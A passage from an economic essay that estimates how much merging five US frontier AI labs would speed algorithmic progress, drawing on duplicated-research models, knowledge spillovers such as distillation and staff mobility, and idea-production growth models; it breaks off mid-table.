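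The percentages apply only to research compute. A merger would not save the compute used to serve customers, because serving Anthropic's customers does not duplicate serving OpenAI's. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. If all five labs divided their compute the same way, freeing 40 percent of their research compute would free 24 percent of their total compute.

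### Counting the saving twice

The benefit of ending duplication is easy to count twice. Suppose five equal labs each have 100 units of research compute and spend half of it on work common to all five. Merging them creates a project with 500 units, five times as much as any single lab. Those 500 units already include the 200 saved on repeated work, so adding the savings again would wrongly suggest a sevenfold advantage.

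But the project can do only 500 units of work. If its five teams carried on as before, they would do 250 units of separate work between them, and each team would also do the same 50 units of common work. That makes 300 units of distinct work, three times as much as one lab does. Ending the repetition raises the total to 500 units, five times as much as one lab does, which is the most the project can do without new chips.

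The 3.5-fold advantage over OpenAI in the previous section also assumes that the pool does everything only once. The figure therefore already includes any gain from ending duplication, and it should be lowered somewhat because a large organisation would certainly still repeat some work.

If we instead compare the merged project with all the labs combined, the saving is a real gain, because the separate labs still repeat work. In the example, distinct work rises from 300 units to 500, a factor of 1.67. With the guessed exponents from the earlier growth model, this much extra experiment compute would at first make algorithmic progress about 14 percent faster. If the saving also freed researchers' time in the same proportion, progress would be about 29 percent faster. With d at 10 percent, the gains would be only 2 and 4 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on d, which nobody has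 measured.

### How similar are the experiments?

Outsiders see little of the labs' unpublished research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has to rank about 300 internal projects at a lab of some 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). If Google DeepMind has a similar number of projects, outsiders can't tell whether 20 of them match OpenAI's or 200. People who have moved between the two companies may have some idea of the overlap, but they are not supposed to disclose it.

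Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a smaller lab, Safe Superintelligence, believes the overlap is large. In late 2025 CTech quoted him as saying that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that "everyone started to do the same thing". He said companies liked pre-training because it was a low-risk way to invest their resources. Sutskever has an interest in this view, since investors in his company are betting on a different approach. He is also talking about strategy, so two labs that both train models on mathematics problems are doing "the same thing" in his sense even if they use different problems and check the answers differently. Each may still learn something the other does not know.

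Reasoning models are a clearer case of independent discovery. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Chen wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, described a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model on the day R1 came out. The three labs did some of the same research, though o1's release four months earlier had shown the other two that such a model was possible.

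Cases like this understate how much effort labs repeat, because people notice when two labs succeed at the same thing but rarely hear when both fail. DeepSeek's paper was unusual in reporting two approaches that had not worked well: scoring each step of a model's reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. At least one other lab has probably spent compute on the same ideas. More generally, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that counts of simultaneous discoveries understate the duplication of effort, although perhaps not severely.

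The Chinese companies' accounts provide further, weaker evidence. Denain and Wu reasoned that a lab behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same, and three uncertain data points are too few to confirm or refute this. Both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes from this that copying does not remove the cost of experimenting.

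There are two possible reasons for that. The followers may be repeating experiments because the leaders keep the results secret, in which case shared records would save a lot of compute. Or each lab may need its own tests, because a setting that works for one model, data mix and type of chip often fails for another. In that case, a merger would save little until the labs adopted a common design. Both reasons are probably partly true, but the spending data cannot show how much each contributes.

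### Repetition worth paying for

Repeated work can still be useful, for example when the second team gets a different answer. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a study of how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. They advised spending most of any increase on the model, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study examined the same question and recommended increasing both in equal proportion. If OpenAI and DeepMind had been a single organisation that assigned each question to one team, the mistake might well have lasted longer.

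A sensible merged project would ask a second team to check important results. But nobody knew in 2020 that this result needed checking, and a manager under pressure to cut duplication might not have funded another study.

Staff also learn from repeating work that others have done. A researcher who has taken a model through a difficult training run recognises the next fault faster than one who has only read about such runs, so a lab that does each piece of work once will have fewer people who know how to do it. A second team also sometimes finds a cheaper or more reliable version of a method, even when it is only trying to copy the first team.

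The formula can account for this by counting only wasteful repetition. If the five labs spend half their research compute on common work, and a quarter of the repetition is worth keeping, pooling frees 30 percent of the total instead of 40 percent. The one-quarter figure is as much a guess as d.

### Wasteful races can still be fast

Economists have studied duplicated research for decades, mostly through models of firms racing for a patent. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, the best known of the early models, n identical firms each invest an amount x in research. A firm's investment gives it a constant chance h(x) per year of making the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The expected wait for the first discovery is

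1 / (n × h(x))

If each of five labs has a 20 percent annual rate of discovery, the first success takes one year on average, compared with five years if there is only one such lab.

Loury found two kinds of waste. Each firm invests more than a planner would choose, because it ignores the harm its success does to the others' chances. Too many firms also enter, until competition has used up the profits. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the level best for society.

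These results concern the cost of research rather than its speed. In Loury's model, competing firms spend more than is best for society, but the discovery comes sooner when there are more of them, even though each firm invests less as rivals join. A merger that closed four of the five labs to save money would therefore delay the discovery, while one that kept all five teams and their budgets would not change the expected date. This is because the model gives each team an independent chance of success and assumes that none repeats another's experiments. The results are therefore more relevant to Schneier and Sanders, who want to spend less on training, than to someone who wants to beat China.

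The model leaves out the kind of duplication that a merged project could most easily prevent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in models like Loury's, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can get ahead. In the model, a lab that has ruled out a hundred bad ideas is no closer to success than one that has just started. Real research accumulates, so if two labs each have to rule out the same hundred ideas, sharing the results saves both time. The assumption that the winner takes everything doesn't fit AI very well either, since several labs earn billions of dollars from competing AI models.

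Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competing firms crowd into the areas with the highest returns because nobody can own an unsolved problem. OpenAI, for example, cannot reserve the problem of making models better at programming, so every lab works on it. A merged project could assign it to one team and move the others to other problems, but this would speed up progress only if management chose the right ones.

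Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, show that rivalry does not always cause excessive duplication. In their model, two firms choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that may not work. The firms behave exactly as a cartel would if they are equally good at exploiting the new method, or if there is no patent protection. Otherwise they put too much duplicate effort into the new method. The result without patents may not apply to AI labs, even though they protect their methods mainly through secrecy, because the model assumes that the firms share a belief about whether the new method will work. Rival labs that hide their failures from each other often won't share that belief.

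### When a merger could increase innovation

Research on patent races is more about the number of competitors than about mergers. *A simple model of mergers and innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) studies mergers directly and finds that the merging firms always reduce their research effort. Outside firms do more in response, but total innovation tends to fall. The merging firms cut back because any sales one might have won from the other would now come from the same company. The European Commission used this theory when it reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont.

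Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, replied that the result depends on a hidden assumption that the merged firm keeps dividing its money equally between its two laboratories. If a laboratory's chance of success is proportional to its budget, and two equally funded laboratories each have a 50 percent chance, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. In a quarter of cases both succeed, and the second success adds nothing. Giving the whole budget to one laboratory would make its success certain.

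Diminishing returns work against this, because the second half of a budget achieves less than the first. In one of their examples, a laboratory's chance of success is the square root of its budget, so a budget of 0.25 gives it a 50 percent chance and a budget of 1 guarantees success. If the innovation is worth 1 on the same scale, merging two firms reduces the chance that anyone succeeds from 64 to 56 percent. If it is worth 3, the merged firm closes one laboratory and gives the other a budget of 1, which raises the chance of success from 98 to 100 percent and cuts total spending by about a third.

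Denicolò and Polo do not assume that the merger makes researchers more productive. In their model, the merger helps only by moving money between laboratories, and it is more likely to help when the innovation is very valuable, when returns to research diminish slowly, and when the firms' projects tend to succeed or fail together. The consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie, which both advise on mergers, sponsored the project that produced the paper. The sponsorship does not affect the algebra, which is short enough to check by hand.

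A frontier AI breakthrough would easily meet the first condition. Sutskever's description of the industry suggests that the labs' projects are strongly correlated, which would meet the third. The evidence on returns is less favourable. Denicolò and Polo cite estimates that a 1 percent increase in research spending raises invention by about half to two-thirds of a percent, and their square-root example uses the lower figure.

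A government project's budget would not depend on how much the merged firm expected to earn, so we can hold spending fixed and consider only how to divide it. In the square-root example, if the total budget is half of what one laboratory needs to guarantee success, splitting it between two laboratories gives a 75 percent chance of success, while giving it all to one gives 71 percent. With the full amount, the chances are 91 percent for two laboratories and 100 percent for one. Concentration is better when money can nearly guarantee the result, as it can for cleaning a data set or repeating a known training procedure, and a merged project could reasonably do such work once. This case for concentration does not extend to the search for a new method, because no budget comes close to guaranteeing success there.

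A merger may reduce the variety of approaches that labs try, as well as routine duplication. *The road not taken* models firms choosing among approaches with different costs, where more firms pursue the cheap approaches than the expensive ones. In the model, having fewer firms never increases duplication or the variety of approaches tried, and usually reduces each.

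## How much do rival labs already learn from each other?

The only knowledge a merger can add is what labs do not already get from each other. If OpenAI's researchers would learn within a month what Google DeepMind discovered today, merging the two teams saves a month. If they would never learn it, the merger saves them all the work of making the discovery themselves. Economists call it a spillover when one firm uses knowledge that another paid for, without paying the full cost itself. The larger these spillovers already are, the less a merged project would gain from sharing results.

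Labs learn about each other's work through papers, open models, staff who change employers, informal talk, studying finished products, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). These channels differ considerably in speed and in how much a frontier lab can learn from them.

### Papers and open models

In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and any rival could use it. The leading American labs now reveal much less about their best models, but some useful methods still appear in public. Anson Ho of Epoch AI mentions two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. Large labs still follow the academic literature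 because of methods like these. They may gain more from a published method than its inventors do, because some innovations, including the Transformer, save a larger share of compute as training runs grow.

A company can also release a model's weights, the values of its parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model. Rivals can then see the design of the network, but not how the company chose and cleaned its training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Rivals still have to work out for themselves how to choose and clean data, which takes up a good share of a lab's experiments.

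Companies can also stop releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open models were the path forward, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Ho notes that Alibaba still released most of its models openly but kept the best ones closed.

### Staff who change employer

Most of the American labs are based in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic the following Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids her to take code or documents, but she will remember that a promising method failed at large scale, and she will steer her new colleagues away from it without having to explain why.

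In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, describes researchers as scarce, hard to replace and extremely mobile, but gives no figures for how often they move. Anthropic began when a group of senior employees left OpenAI, taking with them years of experience in training large models.

Researchers move both to and from the leading labs, but higher pay draws them towards the labs with the most compute. Ho estimates that an early-career researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Some people have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while others have left universities and smaller labs for the leaders. The leading lab therefore probably gains at least as much knowledge from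 new hires as it loses through departures.

A single hire brings only part of what a lab knows because, as jhallard points out, expertise is divided among specialists in network design, optimisation, reinforcement learning, numerical stability and other fields. Anthropic's founders had the advantage of leaving OpenAI together. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it had still not rejoined the leading group. The recruits' knowledge may have been less useful without their old colleagues and tools, or Meta's problem may not have been a lack of knowledge.

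### Informal talk

Many researchers at rival labs live in the same few towns around San Francisco Bay, and they have friends, former colleagues and sometimes partners at the other labs. Even without technical details, a hint that another lab has given up on an idea, or is hiring heavily to pursue one, may save months of work.

Gossip between labs is hard to measure, and the most interesting evidence about it is hearsay. Ho heard that Anthropic reproduced the main idea of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within about two weeks of its announcement, and he found this believable. He adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the idea may have stayed secret for months until the announcement showed outsiders that it worked.

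### Learning from a finished product

AlphaFold 2 is a well-documented example of outsiders reconstructing a secret method. In late 2020, this DeepMind system far outperformed its competitors at CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind had revealed that a single network turned groups of related protein sequences into a finished structure, using attention (the mechanism that lets a Transformer relate different parts of its input) and a final module that handled three-dimensional geometry. It had not revealed the exact design, the loss functions or the training methods.

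Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, where 100 percent is perfect, it scored about 80 percent on the CASP14 proteins, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Ho, who read these scores off a published chart, estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute. They recovered much of AlphaFold 2's performance from a rough description, but their predictions were still about twice as far from perfect. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs, so we don't know whether they would have closed the remaining gap without it.

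Reasoning models spread faster, since R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed o1 by only four months. R1 also apparently needed far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Ho attributes part of the rapid spread to a "four minute mile" effect, in which labs put serious effort into something once another lab has shown that it is possible. No lab can keep that possibility secret while selling the product.

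### Distillation

With distillation, a lab can acquire some of the abilities of a rival's model without learning how the rival achieved them. It sends the rival's model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mostly wanted Claude's abilities in programming, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, the largest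 more than ten times the size of MiniMax's.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
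| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

The periods differ too much for a direct ranking. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks, about half of Alibaba's average rate and three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that restrict their chip supply. China's Ministry of Commerce called similar American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

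The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Three American security agencies made the strongest claim in September, when they said distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how six Chinese firms developed their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technical evidence is more modest. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers, it scored 73 percent on AIME, a school mathematics competition, compared with 80 for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62 percent, compared with 72 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 percent on AIME and 34 percent on GPQA. The training used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

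Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab match a wide range of abilities with several times less compute. He doubts that it could reduce compute tenfold, and warns that distilled models often do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks. They also still need their own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert considers the benefits very uneven. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says they are greatest for abilities where a lab does not yet have its own full training process.

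None of the labs that Anthropic accused would be part of an American merger. The labs that would merge have less to gain from distillation, because most of them have full training processes and a lab that leads in some area has no better model to copy. American firms commonly use the same methods to train cheaper models behind the frontier, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to train a rival model on Claude. A merged project could train each model on the others' answers without breaking any rules. It would benefit most where the labs have different strengths, as when OpenAI's early work on reasoning gave it an advantage in mathematics.

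### How quickly rivals catch up

The lead among frontier models changes hands often. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, GPT-4 led for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, at a little over three months.

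If a training run takes about three months, as Ho supposes, a lab that learned something from a rival's release could not have a new model ready within seven weeks. The next leader must usually have been in training already. Frequent changes of leader therefore indicate that the labs were close together before each release. They may have been close because ideas had spread earlier, but similar amounts of compute and independent discovery would produce the same pattern, especially when companies release models at different times of the year.

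The gap between open and closed models is another measure, since most developers of open models have less compute than the leaders and rely more on others' findings. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September 2026 that the best ones were 4.4 months behind the best closed models, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch's estimate was four months. Tom's Hardware points out that the best open models are too large for most users to run. The best one that fits on a single server is considerably further behind.

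The British AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months in tests of hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran only a few of them.

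In the most recent comparison, which runs to December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long after the first closed model with an equal or better score each open model was released. Most lags were between two and six months, according to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, Amazon's Ergo 175 days, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. These examples don't show a steady trend, but all the lags are short compared with the year that GPT-4 spent in the lead.

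### How long secrets last

A four-month lag can exaggerate how long knowledge takes to spread, because the follower spends part of that time training its new model and may have learned the method after only a few weeks. Distillation shortens the lag by letting a follower match a result without discovering the method behind it.

These comparisons count from a closed model's release, but labs may have known its methods for months by then. Labs also never release some models to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its most restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but many attempts to distil the models it sold openly. Rivals can learn little about a model they can't use, except through staff and gossip.

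Labs have also become better at protecting the models they do sell. In October 2026 Anthropic said that, in early results, new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, EconoTimes reported. If these measures keep working, open models could again fall further behind, though researchers can still move to rival labs.

Some secrets probably last much longer than others. A broad idea, such as rewarding a model for solving problems step by step, becomes obvious to rivals soon after the product appears, but they may never learn the details of a data mixture or which experiments failed. A merger would therefore add most by pooling this hidden knowledge, where duplicated work is also hardest for outsiders to see.

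### Does a tenfold compute gap survive?

Ho uses much of this evidence to argue that spillovers are weaker than they look. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and he thinks companies with so little compute probably can't catch up by learning from the leaders, though he admits the evidence is limited.

One of his reasons is that knowledge flows both ways. If a small lab and a large one adopt the same trick, each becomes more efficient and the large lab still has ten times the compute. The follower would also be late. Even if it understood a new model completely on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Finally, he cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms in the same field of technology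 increase their research by 10 percent. He concedes that market value is not directly comparable with model quality, but the effect looks too small to replace nine-tenths of a lab's chips.

His argument is about whether followers can overtake the leader. It is consistent with the view that a merger would add little knowledge, and partly supports it. If ideas flow from small labs to large ones as readily as the other way, the leader already benefits from much of its rivals' research. The compute gaps among the five American labs are also much smaller than tenfold, since even the smallest has about a third of OpenAI's compute. Spillovers too weak to help MiniMax catch up could still keep labs of similar size roughly level.

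### What would a merger add to existing spillovers?

A simple formula shows how much depends on these leaks. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a share s of the rivals' research already reaches the leading lab in a usable form:

useful research input = own research + s × rivals' research

If we use each lab's compute as a rough measure of its research, OpenAI has 1.74 million units of its own and its four rivals have 4.38 million between them. Merging the five labs gives OpenAI's researchers access to everything, so their useful input rises by a factor of

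3.5 / (1 + 2.5 × s)

The last column of the table applies the earlier growth model, with its guessed exponent of one half, to this increase in research input.

| Share already reaching the leader (s) | Increase in useful research input from merging | Initial increase in the speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 times | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 times | 10% |
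| 1 | none | none |

If a quarter of the rivals' research already reaches the leader through leaks, the benefit of merging falls from 3.5 times to 2.2 times. The formula also assumes that none of the rivals' research duplicates the leader's own. The leader would learn nothing new from duplicated work, whether it came through a leak or a merger.

Nobody has measured s, but the lags allow a rough guess. Suppose that everything leaks eventually, after a delay of L months, and that the rivals' research grows fourfold a year along with their compute. The results that reach the leader today come from a time when its rivals were doing less research, so

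s = 4^(−L/12)

If research takes two months to reach rivals, s is 0.79 and merging would increase the leader's useful research input by a factor of about 1.2. With a four-month delay, s is 0.63 and the factor is about 1.4. With a seven-month delay, s is 0.45 and the factor is about 1.7. If half of the research never leaks and the rest takes four months, s drops to 0.31 and the factor rises to 2. A range of 1.2 to 2 seems reasonable given how quickly rivals have caught up, and it is well below 3.5. If one lab got better at keeping its secrets, the factor would rise for the others.

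This calculation covers only knowledge. Even if OpenAI learned everything DeepMind knows, it would still have no more than 1.74 million H100e to train on. A pool of all five labs could therefore gain five or six months from its size alone, even if s equals one. The additional gain from running more experiments is more sensitive to spillovers. The earlier estimate put it at two months after a year, assuming OpenAI learned nothing from its rivals' experiments, but with s at 0.5 it shrinks to less than three weeks.

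The formula also leaves out that a merged project's managers could decide what the rivals' former researchers work on. That could speed up or slow down AI progress, depending on how well the managers choose.

### Would a secured project cut the channels?

Aschenbrenner predicts a secure government project. Such a project would publish little, and its staff could not discuss their work with friends in industry or take it to a new employer. If the project also kept its best models off the market, foreign labs could not distil them. These restrictions could lengthen the American lead without speeding up American research. Labs can adopt some of them on their own, as Anthropic has done by restricting access to its Mythos models.

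The project could still read DeepSeek's papers and download open models while giving away very little. But conversation and hiring work less well when knowledge flows only one way. An outside researcher has little reason to share hints with someone who may not offer any in return, and a new recruit might have to wait for a security clearance. If the project took in all five labs, it would lose little at first, because most of the people worth learning from would be inside. If it merged only two or three, it would lose more, and so would the labs left outside.

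Security rules could also limit knowledge sharing within the project. jhallard expects classified work to divide a lab's staff by clearance and create new barriers to communication. That prediction comes from a thought experiment about a lab under government pressure rather than a real case, but clearances are meant to divide people this way.

The formula can include this effect. Let q be the share of the other teams' research that reaches any one team after the merger. For a team of OpenAI's size, the change in useful research input is

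(1 + 2.5 × q) / (1 + 2.5 × s)

If half of the rivals' research leaked before the merger and 80 percent circulates afterwards, the input rises by a third instead of reaching 1.6 times its earlier level. If security rules reduce circulation to 40 percent, the input falls by about 11 percent, because the researchers would know less about each other's work than they did as competitors.

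## What would combining the researchers add?

The researchers of five labs would probably not make discoveries five times as fast as those of one, even if a merged project shared every result freely. Some would try the same ideas, and others would wait for the same chips or for the same experiment to finish. The growth model in the earlier sections accounts for this with the exponent λ, whose value of one half is a guess.

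### Five times the people

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes its later application to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Its central equation, the idea production function, makes the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A proportional to R^λ, where R is the research input. If R rises fivefold and nothing else changes, A at first grows 5^λ times as fast.

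| λ | Speed of discovery with five times the input | Output per researcher, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.9 times | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% |
| 0.75 | 3.3 times | 67% |
| 1 | 5 times | 100% |

Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" and disagree about its size. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set λ at one for their main results and tried 0.75 as a check. Their better-known finding is about β, the exponent for how much harder discoveries become. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

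Direct estimates of λ don't help much. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, they got 1.33, with a standard error above 0.8. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that the team could not separate λ from β, or even rule out that extra researchers had no effect.

They got a firmer estimate, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish already has much of what a merger is supposed to bring, because its contributors work on one program and test their changes on a common platform with public results. The returns to extra effort still diminish quickly, which suggests that secrecy between rivals is not the main cause of a low λ. But the input in this estimate is the number of tests rather than the number of people, and volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising.

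Bloom and colleagues also suspect that λ is lower when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and a merger would be very sudden. But part of the usual loss comes from hiring less talented people as a field expands, and a merger would avoid that part because everyone involved already works at a frontier lab.

The table compares the merged project with a single lab that learns nothing from the others. If results already spread quickly, the five labs together get the benefit of 5^λ without merging, and a merger helps only if it changes λ or the overall productivity of the research. With the leaks estimated in the previous section, merging would raise the leading lab's useful research input by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Research input is growing anyway, so we can convert this gain into time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,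 assume that the labs' staff and experiment compute both roughly triple every year. At that rate, the leader's input grows by a factor of 1.2 in two months and doubles in less than eight, so in the model a merger eventually puts algorithms two to eight months ahead.

The result does not depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is useful because the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. But it assumes that the merger leaves λ unchanged.

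### Could better management raise λ?

Small changes in λ matter. If we count one lab's staff as one unit of input, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the output of five combined labs by 17 percent, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces output by 15 percent.

A single management could raise λ by cancelling duplicate experiments and giving everyone the same tools, but experiments that depend on each other's results would still have to run in sequence.

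A larger project is also harder to coordinate. A lab with 500 people has about 125,000 pairs of colleagues who might need to talk to each other, while a project with 2,500 people has about 3.1 million, or 25 times as many. Managers deal with this by dividing people into departments, but the departments then know less about each other's work. OpenAI's research chief already ranks about 300 projects, and merging five labs of that size would give him 1,500. He could delegate most of the ranking, but then several managers would again be choosing projects without fully knowing what the others had chosen.

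The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, but adding people does not help with a problem that none of them can solve. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this as implausible.

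This objection may favour a merger, because labs have different strengths. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks. One lab's specialists supply four units of work on the first task and one on the second, while another lab has the opposite balance. If the tasks complement each other as strongly as Tadepalli assumes, each lab's weaker side limits it to about 1.7 units of research. Together they have five units of work on each task and produce five units of research, 45 percent more than the roughly 3.4 they produced apart. Real labs are less lopsided, and they can also fix a weakness by hiring. But a project combining OpenAI's specialists in reasoning with Google DeepMind's in protein structure would have abilities that neither lab has alone.

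### Small teams and large ones

The best-known evidence on team size comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 paper by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. It analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and measured how far each one displaced the work it built on.

Their measure uses later citations. A later paper counts in a work's favour if it cites that work but none of the sources the work relied on, which suggests that people now start from the new work. It counts against the work if it cites both. Papers that cite only the older sources count as neutral:

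D = (cite only the new work − cite both) / (all three groups)

If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite only its sources and two cite both, D is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams scored higher, and that the same people scored higher when they worked in smaller teams. Large teams more often developed ideas that were already popular.

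Critics have pointed out that D tends towards zero as reference lists get longer. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so changes in citation habits could explain some of the relationship between team size and D. People may also form large teams because they want to develop a known idea, in which case the team's size did not make the work less original. AI labs publish too little of their best work for anyone to calculate D for it.

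The finding, even if correct, applies to teams rather than whole organisations, and a merged project could employ 2,500 researchers in groups of five. The danger is that it would assign most of its people to a huge training run, the one thing small labs cannot do. Development work is still valuable, because much of the progress in language models has come from making known methods work at a larger scale.

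### Can researchers replace chips?

So far R has stood for people and experiment compute together. How they combine matters a lot when only one of them increases. If a lab hires more people but buys no chips, the new hires may find better ideas and design experiments that need less compute, or they may just wait for time on the existing chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above one, plenty of one input makes up fairly well for a shortage of the other. When it is below one, the scarcer input holds back the research, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights for compute C and labour L, the standard formula is

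research effort = (½ C^p + ½ L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If labs used far more compute per employee in response, that would suggest compute can replace people. From 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means compute and researchers substitute for each other easily.

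They then tried another version of the model, which measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. These experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, so a lab with twice the chips may not be able to run more of them. In this version, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price of a computing operation had fallen, but the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages.

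The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had total headcounts, not numbers of researchers, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They took the ratio of research to training compute, one to three, from a single report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every lab in every year. When they calculated compute prices differently in one check, their first estimate fell from above one (2.58) to below it (0.89). Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive. That group suggests that labs randomly vary the staff and compute they give teams, or at least ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

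A merger comes closest to that last case, because each lab brings its chips along with its people. Compute per researcher stays roughly the same on average, though it evens out somewhat between the labs.

| σ | Only people, or only compute, rises fivefold | Both rise fivefold |
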